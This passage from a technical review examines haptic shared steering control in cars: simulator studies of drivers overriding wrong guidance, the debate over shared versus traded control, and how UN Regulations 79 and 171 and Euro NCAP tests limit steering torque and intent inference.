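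If the driver is asleep, nobody is steering once the controller withdraws, so lane keeping is the better choice. The controller therefore also needs a measure of whether the driver is awake, because the probability of a lane change does not indicate this.

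## Whether drivers can overcome wrong guidance in simulator experiments

When the motor pulls the wheel the wrong way, the driver has to notice, decide to resist and push hard enough before the car reaches whatever it is heading for. Several simulator experiments have measured how often drivers manage this. Most used guidance that missed an obstacle or followed a fixed wrong path, so their results are more relevant to a system that mistakes a swerve for drift than to one that guesses wrong about a lane change.

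### An obstacle 1.4 seconds away

Mulder and Abbink tested evasive manoeuvres in a fixed-base (non-moving) simulator. With 1.4 seconds to contact, working haptic support cut the share of obstacles hit from 21.2% to 15.2%. When the support failed and drivers had to override it, they hit 64.7%. Full automation with the same failure would have hit every obstacle, so the drivers prevented about a third of the collisions. The failure did not significantly change how long they spent in the opposite lane.

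Working support removed 6 hits per 100 obstacles, and failed support added more than 43. If the support fails in a share f of emergencies, the overall hit rate is

hit rate = 15.2% × (1 − f) + 64.7% × f

This reaches the unaided 21.2% when f is 0.12, so a system that failed in more than about one emergency in eight would do more harm than good.

Lowering the gain cannot help much in 1.4 seconds. Yan and colleagues' controller takes half a second to a second to detect a conflict, and its torque then takes another second to fall by half. Even if a driver pushed back immediately, the motor would still be at 70% to 99% of full strength on contact. Nishimura and colleagues tuned their gain to reach its minimum even later, around the middle of a lane change.

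*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) discusses a simulator experiment in which 48 people encountered a pedestrian and the car steered to avoid a collision. A soft motor led to significantly fewer collisions than a stiff one when the automation was faulty, but significantly more when it steered correctly. In one kind of fault, the automation steered into oncoming traffic, with a torque similar to that of a false lane change.

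Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues (2018) note in *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control* that a high level of haptic authority makes drivers less willing to accept the system. They tried two algorithms that vary the level.

### Four seconds and a warning

Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, gave drivers more time. Eleven people steered a simulated military vehicle along a winding road at a fixed 10 m/s (36 km/h), keeping to the centreline except to avoid ten obstacles placed on it. Each obstacle appeared 40 m ahead, about four seconds before the vehicle would reach it. In every run the researchers hid two obstacles from the driver and two from the automation, so each had to steer around obstacles the other could not detect.

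The experiment compared three ways of dividing the steering. With "active safety", the driver steered until the automation predicted a collision and took over. With "autopilot", the automation steered until the driver pressed a button. With haptic shared control, the driver kept both hands on the wheel while the motor applied torque throughout. The table shows how many obstacles the drivers hit with each.

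| Scheme | Both could see it | Hidden from the driver | Hidden from the automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active safety | 3 of 198 (1.5%) | 19 of 66 (28.8%) | 0 of 66 |
| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 (0.5%) | 3 of 66 (4.5%) | 2 of 66 (3.0%) |
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 (2.5%) | 4 of 66 (6.1%) | 1 of 66 (1.5%) |

The last column shows the results for wrong guidance. Under shared control, the motor kept pulling towards the centreline, where the obstacle stood, and drivers still avoided 64 of 66 obstacles. This does not show that shared control is better than a button, because the difference between two hits and one is too small to be meaningful. Even if all 66 encounters were independent, two hits would be compatible with a true hit rate from about 0.4% to 10%.

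The 28.8% difference in hits was the only significant one between the schemes. When the active safety system steered around an obstacle that the driver could not see, drivers often refused to let go of the wheel and steered into it. The motor's correction was right, but the drivers had no way to tell it from a mistake.

Sharing control also created some errors. Drivers alone avoided all 264 obstacles they could see, and the automation alone avoided all 24 it could detect. Together they hit 9 of the 594 obstacles that the driver could see and the automation could detect.

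The way the motor worked may have made it harder to resist than Bhardwaj and colleagues intended. Its command combined a term proportional to the difference between the planned and actual wheel angles with a term that accumulated that difference over time. With the settings they used, half a second of constant disagreement doubled the command. The automation recalculated its plan every 0.3 seconds from the car's current state, which should have limited this growth. The researchers chose the settings so that drivers could easily override the motor, but afterwards suspected that they had still given it too much authority.

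These results are milder than Mulder and Abbink's for several reasons. Moving a car sideways by a given distance in 1.4 seconds takes about eight times the acceleration needed in four seconds, and the driver's reaction time increases the difference. The speed was also low. Most importantly, drivers knew that the automation would miss two of the ten obstacles in each run, and Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that people probably handle a rare fault very differently.

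Even with that warning, drivers steered later around obstacles that the automation had missed. Under shared control, they were more than a metre off the centreline 12.1 m before an obstacle that the automation had detected, but only 9.7 m before one that it had missed. At 10 m/s, that is a delay of about a quarter of a second. The delay was a third of a second with autopilot and 0.05 seconds with active safety, where drivers were steering for themselves. The researchers think drivers mistook the missed obstacles for ones the automation had detected and relied on the motor to avoid them.

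### Silent failures while overtaking

The overtaking experiment by George and colleagues comes closer to a lane change. Their 24 drivers wore a virtual-reality headset and steered along a two-way rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, passing slower vehicles by moving into the oncoming lane. Each did one manual run and eight automated ones, four with haptic shared control and four with traded control. In every automated run, the car followed a recorded path that led into the side of a motorcycle, with no warning, unless the driver intervened.

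For each measure, the researchers divided the difference between the two modes by the measure's standard deviation, so that measures with different units could share one scale.

| Measure | Traded control compared with shared control | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time after the failure | 1.33 longer | < 0.001 |
| Smallest time to collision | 0.35 shorter | 0.03 |
| Largest driver torque | 0.57 higher | < 0.001 |
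| Torque conflict over the run | 0.10 lower | 0.42 |

Drivers sharing control reacted sooner, kept a larger margin to the motorcycle and did not need to push as hard. Conflict was about the same in both modes, although the researchers had expected less under shared control.

The way reaction time was measured may explain part of the gap. Under shared control, a reaction began when the driver's torque opposed the motor's by more than a threshold. The drag of relaxed arms could also exceed that threshold, so some recorded reactions may have been passive. The difference in time to collision, which does not have this problem, is much smaller.

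The data supported only one of the 15 links that the researchers predicted between behaviour and ratings, which was that drivers feel less understood when there is more conflict. Its p-value of 0.001 would remain significant after a correction for 15 tests. One driver felt misunderstood when the car returned to its lane too early and nearly caused a crash. Others disliked strong resistance at the wheel.

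Drivers who reacted later to the failure tended to report more control over the car, so their sense of control was a poor guide to safety. George and colleagues suggest that a late correction has to be larger, and that people may feel a large correction more clearly as their own action. A manufacturer that tuned its steering by asking drivers whether they felt in control could end up favoring settings with which drivers react late.

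These drivers were no more surprised than Bhardwaj's drivers, because the researchers had told them that the automation might cause collisions. It tried to do so in each run of about 100 seconds.

### Experiments on misjudged intent

In these studies the automation missed an obstacle or followed a fixed wrong path, and the drivers' task was to notice. It did not try to infer what the driver wanted. Experiments that deliberately give the system a wrong estimate of the driver's intent are harder to find. *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* comes closest, but its driver was a computer model, so it cannot show whether a surprised person would resist the guidance in time.

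Some experiments with human drivers contain unplanned intent errors. Nishimura and colleagues' motor resisted drivers at the start of their lane changes, but every assisted run used a controller designed to switch lanes eventually. The motor did not keep pulling back in any run, so the experiment cannot show how much a lasting error would have hindered drivers. Yan and colleagues also did not introduce errors deliberately.

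*Highly Automated Driving* (Van Dintel, 2019), a Delft master's thesis, examines what happens when the system predicts the manoeuvre correctly but the pace wrongly. Thirty people in a moving-base simulator played Angry Birds while the car drove itself at 100 km/h. A stationary car then appeared in their lane, and a warning gave them five or seven seconds to take over and steer round it. In half of the runs, the automation switched off when they took over. In the others, it kept guiding them and started to help with a lane change when the time to line crossing fell below a threshold. The threshold was higher with the turn signal on, so help began sooner.

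The assisted lane change always took four seconds. In the urgent cases, drivers needed about two seconds to react, which left three seconds before they reached the stationary car. The guidance was still partway through the lane change when they passed the car, and they passed closer to it than drivers without assistance. Torque conflicts were significantly higher in the urgent cases than in the others.

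The guidance also helped drivers get clear of a collision earlier, accelerate less sharply sideways and follow a more consistent path. They had one collision with guidance and four without, but with 300 takeovers in each mode, that difference could easily be chance. All five happened because the driver reacted too late to the warning, so they are weak evidence about the guidance. Van Dintel replaced these runs with each driver's average before the analysis, so the other measures leave out the worst outcomes. Because of a logging error, drivers also had only five seconds in 45 of the 150 takeovers without guidance that should have allowed seven.

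### When the help stops

A controller that fades out during a conflict also removes support that the driver may have come to rely on. De Winter and colleagues' debate draws on a simulator experiment that measured the effect of losing such support. Thirty-two people drove at 100 km/h along a winding single-lane road, once without support and once with each of four kinds of steering guidance. The guidance switched off without warning 41 m, or about 1.5 seconds, before a bend. The table shows the largest distance from the lane centre, averaged across drivers, in that bend and in an identical one earlier in the run.

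| Guidance | Bend with guidance | Bend after it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 m | 0.46 m |
| Only when the predicted error passes 0.5 m | 0.42 m | 0.46 m |
| The same, but pulling back to within 0.1 m | 0.37 m | 0.48 m |
| Continuous | 0.34 m | 0.56 m |
| Continuous, double strength | 0.27 m | 0.68 m |

The guidance that helped drivers most while it worked left them worst off when it stopped. After the strongest version stopped, drivers strayed significantly further than people who had driven the whole way unaided. Most drivers whose guidance acted only near the edge of the lane did not notice that it had stopped.

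The effect lasted only a few seconds. The researchers noted that after the strongest guidance stopped, the shortest time to line crossing still averaged 3.7 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds in the long unaided drive before the bend. That comparison understates the effect, because the minimum over six and a half minutes of driving is almost bound to be lower than the minimum over 14 seconds. In the same bend, the shortest time for unaided drivers was 5.2 seconds.

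Some drivers resisted the strongest guidance, while others almost let go of the wheel. Letting go made some sense, since the motor alone would have kept the car an average of 0.16 m from the lane centre, compared with 0.23 m for unaided drivers.

Drivers who were pushing against continuous guidance just before it stopped tended to veer further towards the inside of the bend. This matters for controllers that fade out on conflict, because they withdraw guidance when the driver is pushing against it. These controllers take about a second to remove their torque, which should soften the effect, but the experiment did not include a gradual fade-out.

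Even guidance that works can lead people to drive faster. In another study that de Winter and colleagues cite, drivers averaged 113.3 km/h with shared steering and 105.7 km/h without it. This 7% increase in speed means 15% more energy in a crash. Reducing the guidance torque above a set speed prevented the speed increase.

### The dispute over shared and traded control

The three authors disagree about what to conclude from such results, and their article grew out of ten years of debating the question in front of students. Abbink argues for haptic shared control, de Winter for traded control, and Petermeijer tries to settle the matter.

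Abbink argues that as long as automation makes mistakes on ordinary roads and the law holds the driver responsible for them, the driver has to be ready to act within seconds. But people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. Airlines can manage with traded control because they select and train pilots and put two in the cockpit, and pilots usually have far more time to respond. Car drivers have none of these advantages. Abbink proposes shared control instead, because it gives drivers continuous feedback through the wheel and the system can learn from their corrections and adjust its path.

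Abbink's most striking evidence is an experiment in which the automation failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed on the road, while all those who had been supervising the automation drove off it. He accepts that traded control becomes the better choice once manufacturers take responsibility for what the automation does.

De Winter replies that a total failure at the worst possible moment is rare, and that the benefits of shared control in ordinary driving are small. On a narrow road, shared control brought drivers 1.3 cm closer to the lane centre on average. He sees no reason to keep a person in the loop if accuracy is the aim, because a machine steers more accurately. He also thinks drivers may not feel the guidance when they are already close to the planned path, and may then lose track of whether it is on.

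Lane changes are one of his main objections. A model of the driver's intent can reduce conflicts over them, but it will never be perfect, and drivers who find the pushing annoying will switch the system off. In one study of production cars, drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, and discomfort was one of the explanations.

De Winter's case is strongest in emergencies. Using the pedestrian experiment, he assumes that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in 1%. In 1,000 emergencies, he estimates 10 collisions if the automation steers alone, 55 if it shares the wheel with strong guidance and 228 with weak guidance. In this calculation, drivers interfere with correct steering far more often than they have a chance to prevent a mistake.

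That calculation covers only emergencies. A system that can take over the steering can also do so needlessly on an empty road, and drivers spend far more time on empty roads than in emergencies. The system's advantage over strong guidance, 45 fewer collisions per 1,000 emergencies, would disappear if, for every 1,000 real emergencies, it also caused 45 crashes in ordinary driving that a driver holding the wheel would have prevented.

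Petermeijer sees little evidence for Abbink's claim that a driver who is physically involved stays mentally involved, since a person can hold the wheel and think about something else. Petermeijer also argues that de Winter proves little by blaming human error for nearly all crashes, because the law makes drivers responsible for controlling the car. A test-track comparison of traded and shared control used the same automation for both, and it steered very close to a parked car. With traded control, the automation switched off when drivers took over, while with shared control, drivers corrected the car but felt the motor pushing back. Both could be annoying, but drivers preferred shared control in that situation.

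He suggests that the choice of control mode depends on how complex the surroundings are. Traded control suits simple roads, such as motorways, where the car can warn the driver well in advance. Shared control suits roads where nobody can predict when the automation will fail, and a crowded city centre may be too complex for either. The article presents this as a hypothesis, and its curves for the three modes are not measurements.

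The two obstacle experiments make it possible to put rough numbers on the role of time. Suppose that automation steering alone never hits an obstacle when it works and always does when it fails. Shared control then produces fewer hits only if the automation fails more often than

f = a / (a + 100% − b)

where a is the hit rate with shared control when the automation works and b is the rate when it fails.

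| Experiment | Time to react | a | b | Failure rate above which sharing is safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulder and Abbink | 1.4 s | 15.2% | 64.7% | 30% |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | 4 s | 0.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

With four seconds, shared control is safer than automation alone if the automation misses more than about one obstacle in 200, although that figure rests on a single hit in 198. With 1.4 seconds, the automation would have to fail in almost a third of emergencies before shared control was safer. At that failure rate, unaided drivers would do better than either, because they hit only 21.2% of obstacles. On these figures, shared control is never the best of the three choices at 1.4 seconds.

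A lane change usually allows more time than that, but unlike obstacle avoidance, it depends on the driver's intent, which neither experiment covers. Better sensors can help the automation miss fewer obstacles, but a road-facing camera cannot detect whether the driver wants to overtake. Under traded control, the driver would have to request the lane change or approve one that the car proposes. Under shared control, the system can estimate the driver's intent, and the driver can correct it through the steering wheel.

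## Torque limits, override rules and intent reading in cars on sale

In cars on sale, the driver usually has to request a lane change, and the steering motor must be weak enough for the driver to overpower. UN vehicle regulations set both requirements, and cars score higher in consumer tests if they are easier to override than the regulations require. A wrong intent estimate can therefore do less harm than in a simulator, where researchers can connect a learned model directly to a strong motor.

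### How production cars read the driver

Drivers declare their intent with the turn signal, so the car does not have to infer it from behaviour. Lane keeping commonly stops resisting while the signal is on, and cars that can steer into the next lane depend on it. Under the 2018 text of UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment, an assisted lane change starts only when the driver switches on the signal by hand. The car must then wait at least one second before moving sideways, and its front tyre must cross the line between three and five seconds after the signal. Until the tyre crosses, the system must abandon the lane change if the driver cancels the signal, steers against the system or is not holding the wheel.

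The regulation also requires a check of the next lane, which Yan and colleagues' research controller did not make. The gap to a car approaching from behind must be at least

gap = 0.4 × Δv + Δv² / 6 + 1 × v

where v is the car's own speed and Δv is how much faster the other car is travelling, both in metres per second. The formula gives the other driver 0.4 seconds before braking gently and leaves a one-second gap at the end. For the overtaking driver at 70 km/h, with a car approaching at 130 km/h, the gap is 72 m. The rear sensors need a range of only 55 m, and a car with that minimum could normally change lanes only above about 85 km/h. Below that speed, it must already have detected the car behind and found the gap long enough.

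The second source of evidence is the driver's push on the wheel. Regulation 79 requires that drivers can override steering assistance at any time by a deliberate action. Under the regulation, steering also counts as a sign of attention, so the car must sound a warning if lane keeping corrects it twice within three minutes and the driver does not steer during the corrections.

The third is whether the driver is holding the wheel. Regulation 79 lets lane centring run for 15 seconds without hands before a visual warning, and for 30 before an audible one. It must switch off within another 30 seconds. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers systems that control steering and speed together, shortens the first wait to 5 seconds, or 10 if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road. (UNECE is the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the negotiations on these rules.)

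In the worst kind of false lane change, the driver holds the wheel loosely and lets the motor turn it, so a hands-on sensor would detect nothing wrong.

### A limit that does not depend on the estimate

A torque cap limits the motor's pull whatever the software has concluded, so it still works when the intent estimate is completely wrong.

Wang and colleagues used such a cap in their forearm-muscle experiment. Their 5 Nm motor, with gearing that multiplied its torque by 14, could have applied 70 Nm to the steering wheel. They limited the assistance torque to 5 Nm so that drivers could overrule it at any time. Their strongest guidance used half the gain needed to steer the double lane change automatically.

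Regulation 79 sets its limit as a force on the steering wheel. The effort needed to override lane keeping, lane centring, an assisted lane change or emergency steering must not exceed 50 N. On a wheel with a radius of 0.19 m, that is

50 N × 0.19 m = 9.5 Nm

The limit is five to seven times the average peak torque that Nishimura and colleagues measured in unassisted lane changes. It applies to the driver's whole effort, including any resistance from the tyres, so the motor's torque may have to be lower.

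A draft of UN R79 prohibited "excessive intervention" by the steering. The carmakers' international body, OICA, asked for objective thresholds instead, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016). The final text keeps the phrase but defines it by the 50 N limit and by limits on how sharply the car may move sideways.

Law Insider's *Overriding force test Sample Clauses* reproduces a test for lane centring in which the car follows a curve close to the sharpest its system can handle. The driver then applies force to the steering wheel until the car leaves the lane, and the force must stay below 50 N throughout. The test confirms that a driver can override the system, but it doesn't measure how long a surprised driver takes to decide to do so.

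### Strength and time

A force of 50 N is roughly the weight of 5 kg. GlobalAutoRegs' *OICA-CLEPA bench study* found that all the participants, who came from carmakers and parts suppliers, agreed it was easy to handle. Regulation 79 allows three times as much effort for steering an ordinary car into a tight turn at low speed. Most adults can probably push with 50 N, but it is harder with one hand resting at the bottom of the wheel, and a driver with weak or painful hands may struggle. If the motor's torque stays the same, a smaller steering wheel requires more force from the driver to produce the same torque.

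People tested on a bench also know that the pull is coming. In Hesse and colleagues' study, a needless intervention that peaked at 9.9 Nm pushed most drivers out of their lane. On a wheel with a 0.19 m radius, resisting that torque takes about 52 N, almost exactly the legal limit. Lane centring steers less sharply, but the result shows that a motor force close to the legal limit can still move the car before most drivers recover.

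Limits on sideways motion give the driver time. Regulation 79 limits the extra sideways acceleration in an assisted lane change to 1 m/s², and Regulation 171 sets the figure at 1.5 m/s². If a false lane change started from the lane centre and followed the smooth path used in earlier examples, the side of a 1.8 m wide car would reach the line after these times:

| Peak sideways acceleration | Duration of lane change | Time until the car reaches the line |
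|---|---|---|
| 0.56 m/s² (the usual six-second example) | 6.0 s | 2.1 s |
| 1 m/s² (Regulation 79) | 4.5 s | 1.6 s |
| 1.5 m/s² (Regulation 171) | 3.7 s | 1.3 s |

In 1.3 seconds, a driver has to notice the movement, recognise it as wrong and push against the steering wheel. UNECE Regulation 171 requires the system's actions to stay controllable given the driver's likely reaction time. It suggests measures such as limiting the steering output, changing the car's position in the lane and monitoring the driver, but sets no reaction time for lane changes.

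### Tests that leave the turn signal off

Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme that gives new cars star ratings, now measures how cars respond to drivers who steer without signalling. The programme has no legal force, but manufacturers compete for its points.

Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) includes a "pothole test" for systems that combine lane centring and adaptive cruise control. The car travels at 72 km/h in a 3.5 m lane, and the tester turns the wheel one way and then the other in a smooth four-second wave. This moves the car sideways until its tyres are about 15 cm from the line. A second test uses a larger movement that takes the tyres 50 cm over the line. The tester repeats the pothole manoeuvre with the assistance off to measure how much steering effort the assistance adds.

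A car earns all five points for override torque if the driver needs no more than 2.5 Nm. Above that, the score depends on the increase over unassisted steering, and full marks require an increase of no more than 33%. If a manoeuvre takes 1.6 Nm without assistance and 2.4 Nm with it, the car still gets five points despite the 50% increase. At 2.6 Nm, the increase is 63% and the score drops to three.

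Another 20 points depend on what the assistance does next, and a car can earn them only if the override torque is below 5 Nm. Assistance must continue throughout the pothole manoeuvre. If the car partly crosses the line, assistance may stop but must resume once the car is back in its lane. In a full lane change, it must stop and then resume in the new lane. The scoring rewards a car for telling a small swerve from a lane change without a turn signal. The car can probably do this from its position alone, by waiting to see whether its tyres cross the line.

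These points also affect the main star rating. A car with assisted driving must earn at least half of the 25 points for override torque and response, or it gets no points for driver monitoring. A car that lost all 20 response points could not reach half.

By contrast, Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2026) rewards cars that stay in their lane through an S-bend at up to 130 km/h without any steering from the driver. The second turn tightens to a radius of 374 m, which requires a sideways acceleration of about 3.5 m/s² at 130 km/h. Regulation 79 lets manufacturers specify at most 3 m/s², so a car approved under it would have to slow to about 120 km/h. To score well on both tests, the steering motor has to hold the lane firmly when the driver is passive and give way when the driver pushes against it.

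### When the car may infer intent

Some systems act only when the car is about to leave its lane. For these, Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2026) defines "Driver Intention Monitoring" as software that distinguishes intentional from unintentional lane crossings and suppresses unwanted interventions or warnings.

The protocol measures override torque with a steering robot that holds the wheel still while the car drifts towards a solid line at 70 km/h. To earn the points for drivability, the system must pull with no more than 3 Nm, with an allowance of 0.5 Nm, and must also meet a limit on how quickly it turns the wheel or on how far it then moves the car across the lane. The limit on wheel speed is 20° per second for a slow drift and 40° per second for a fast one, which is five to ten times as fast as a driver turns the wheel in the gentle six-second lane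 change.

The table puts the torque limits side by side, assuming a steering wheel with a radius of 0.19 m.

| Limit | Torque | Force at the rim |
|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP, full marks for assisted driving | 2.5 Nm | 13 N |
| Euro NCAP, lane departure, including the allowance | 3.5 Nm | 18 N |
| Wang and colleagues' experiment | 5 Nm | 26 N |
| UN Regulations 79 and 171 | 9.5 Nm | 50 N |
| Wang and colleagues' motor without a limit | 70 Nm | 368 N |

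Three more points go to cars that combine intent with driver monitoring. The system must reduce its torque or withdraw only when the driver is watching the road, is not impaired, and is steering or otherwise acting as if to leave the lane on purpose. It must return to normal strength immediately if the driver becomes distracted or drowsy, and within a second if the car loses track of the driver's state. This prevents the car from treating a dozing driver's drift as a lane change. The definition of distraction also matters, because drivers look away from the road ahead to check their mirrors before changing lanes. If the car counted that glance as distraction, the wheel would stiffen just before the manoeuvre.

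Switching on the turn signal does not always disable the system. Euro NCAP also tests a driver who signals a lane change and then moves towards a car that is overtaking 10 km/h faster, and the driver's car must still prevent the collision. If both cars are 1.8 m wide, the side of the overtaking car is about 0.6 m beyond the lane line. At a sideways speed of 0.6 m/s, contact comes about a second after the driver's car reaches the line.

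A manufacturer could meet these requirements with a trained network or with hand-written rules, such as weakening the motor when an attentive driver has pushed towards the line for half a second. UNECE requires manufacturers to describe to the approval authority, but not to the public, how they keep the system controllable. The public therefore can't tell from a rating or an approval whether a learned model sets a car's steering torque. Yan and colleagues' network, HOCD and Harmankaya's torque model (which came out of work at Toyota) all ran in simulators, and none of those studies describes a car on sale.

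### Lane changes that the car starts

On a plain reading, the 2024 text of Regulation 171 would not allow a car to start a lane change from an inferred intention, the way Yan and colleagues' controller does. The driver must either explicitly command the manoeuvre or confirm one that the system has proposed. A learned model could still prepare for the lane change by adjusting the car's speed, or reduce the motor's torque when the driver seems to be leaving the lane.

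In June 2026, the countries that apply the regulation adopted a further set of amendments, the 02 series, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, had criticised the draft that January in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). The draft allowed cars to overtake without the driver's confirmation, with hands off the wheel on motorways and hands on it elsewhere, including in towns. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway was concerned that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car could bring these systems too close to automated driving, although the driver stays responsible.

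In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the car has to recognise when the driver objects, rather than work out whether the driver wants to overtake. If the driver's hands are off the wheel, the car can detect no driver torque until the driver takes hold again. The 2024 text already calls for at least three seconds' notice of a system-initiated manoeuvre where possible. With that notice and the fastest lane change in the table above, the driver would have just over four seconds before the car reached the lane line. The drivers in Bhardwaj and colleagues' study nearly always coped in about that time, but they had both hands on the wheel and knew to expect mistakes.

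### Faults and wrong guesses

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics, such as a torque sensor that sticks at 2 Nm. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed, but the design falls short or people misuse it in foreseeable ways. An example is a network that mistakes a mirror glance for a sign that the driver is about to change lanes, even though every part is working.

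A manufacturer can guard against a stuck torque sensor by fitting a second one and comparing the two. There is no such check on a model's reading of driver intent, so evidence that it is reliable has to come from a lot of driving. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous false lane changes happen less than once in 100,000 hours, a manufacturer would need about 300,000 hours of driving without one, and retraining the model could make much of that evidence obsolete. Engineers can measure a torque cap on a test track in far less time, but the cap depends on electronics that can fail, so ISO 26262 still applies to it.

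ISO 26262 also rates how easily drivers can control a hazard, and its worst class covers hazards that fewer than 90% of drivers could control. The needless intervention that Hesse and colleagues tested would belong in that class if there had been a car in the next lane, since only a third of the drivers stayed in their own lane.

Drivers who complain that the wheel is hard to turn can rarely tell whether the cause is a hardware fault or a system that misread their intent. In October 2024, Honda recalled about 1.7 million cars in the United States because a badly made part in the steering gearbox could make the wheel stick. In the Subaru lawsuit described earlier, drivers allege that lane keeping resisted their lane changes, which would mean the system misread their intent if it was working as designed. An investigator could start by checking whether the resistance remains with the assistance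 off, and whether the turn signal was on.

Tesla recalled about two million US cars in December 2023 because the regulator was worried that the checks on driver attention in Autosteer, Tesla's lane-centring system, might not prevent misuse. Tesla's drivers were trusting the steering too much, whereas Subaru's drivers say they had to fight it.

Crash reports are unlikely to show how often cars misread intent. UNECE defines a "safety-critical occurrence" as a collision in which someone is injured and needs medical help, or one that sets off airbags or similar protection. If a motor pulls a driver back towards the old lane and the driver overpowers it, the event does not meet that definition. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an amendment has since added guidance on how national authorities should share information about incidents and remedies, which may help them notice patterns.

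Most evidence of everyday conflict therefore comes from complaints, which do not show how often it happens per kilometre. Autocar India lists overactive lane keeping among common complaints and reports that cars will lose Euro NCAP points for sudden or unwanted interventions. What Car?'s *2026 car safety update* describes a Volvo EX90 fitted with three cameras and an accelerometer to record the forces when lane keeping corrects the steering. Researchers can then compare those forces with the driver's impressions, and Euro NCAP plans to use the results to design tests on real roads.

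### Ask, let go or announce

Designers have three main ways to limit the harm from a wrong estimate.

| Response | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Require declared intent | A guess cannot start a lane change | The motor resists drivers who forget to signal |
| Withdraw when unsure | The driver steers freely during a conflict | A dozing driver may lose lane keeping |
| Announce the plan first | The driver can object before the wheel moves | The driver may miss the message or tire of wrong proposals |

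Requiring a turn signal is the safest way to start a lane change, but it slows the manoeuvre. Under Regulation 79, a driver overtaking at 70 km/h travels 58 to 97 m between signalling and crossing the line, and gets 8 to 14 m closer to the slower car. The system also still misses lane changes by drivers who do not signal, although they can fairly easily overpower a steering motor that meets Euro NCAP's limits.

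Withdrawing assistance suits these drivers and requires much less certainty about their intent than helping with the lane change, as the earlier comparison showed. But the way the assistance stops can be dangerous. UNECE requires manufacturers to prevent rapid switching between active and standby, and it gives keeping lateral control on while the driver's hands are off the wheel as an example of good practice. Drivers who have come to rely on strong guidance may still drift when it fades.

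The car might announce a plan by showing a proposed lane change on the display and waiting for the driver to confirm it. A false estimate of intent would then take only a moment of the driver's attention. This works only if wrong proposals are rare. In the earlier motorway example, Yan and colleagues' network would make more than three proposals a minute, most of them wrong. UNECE allows a proposal only when there is a justifiable reason for the manoeuvre, so the system would have to give more weight to a slower car ahead and a free lane beside it than to a glance in the mirror.
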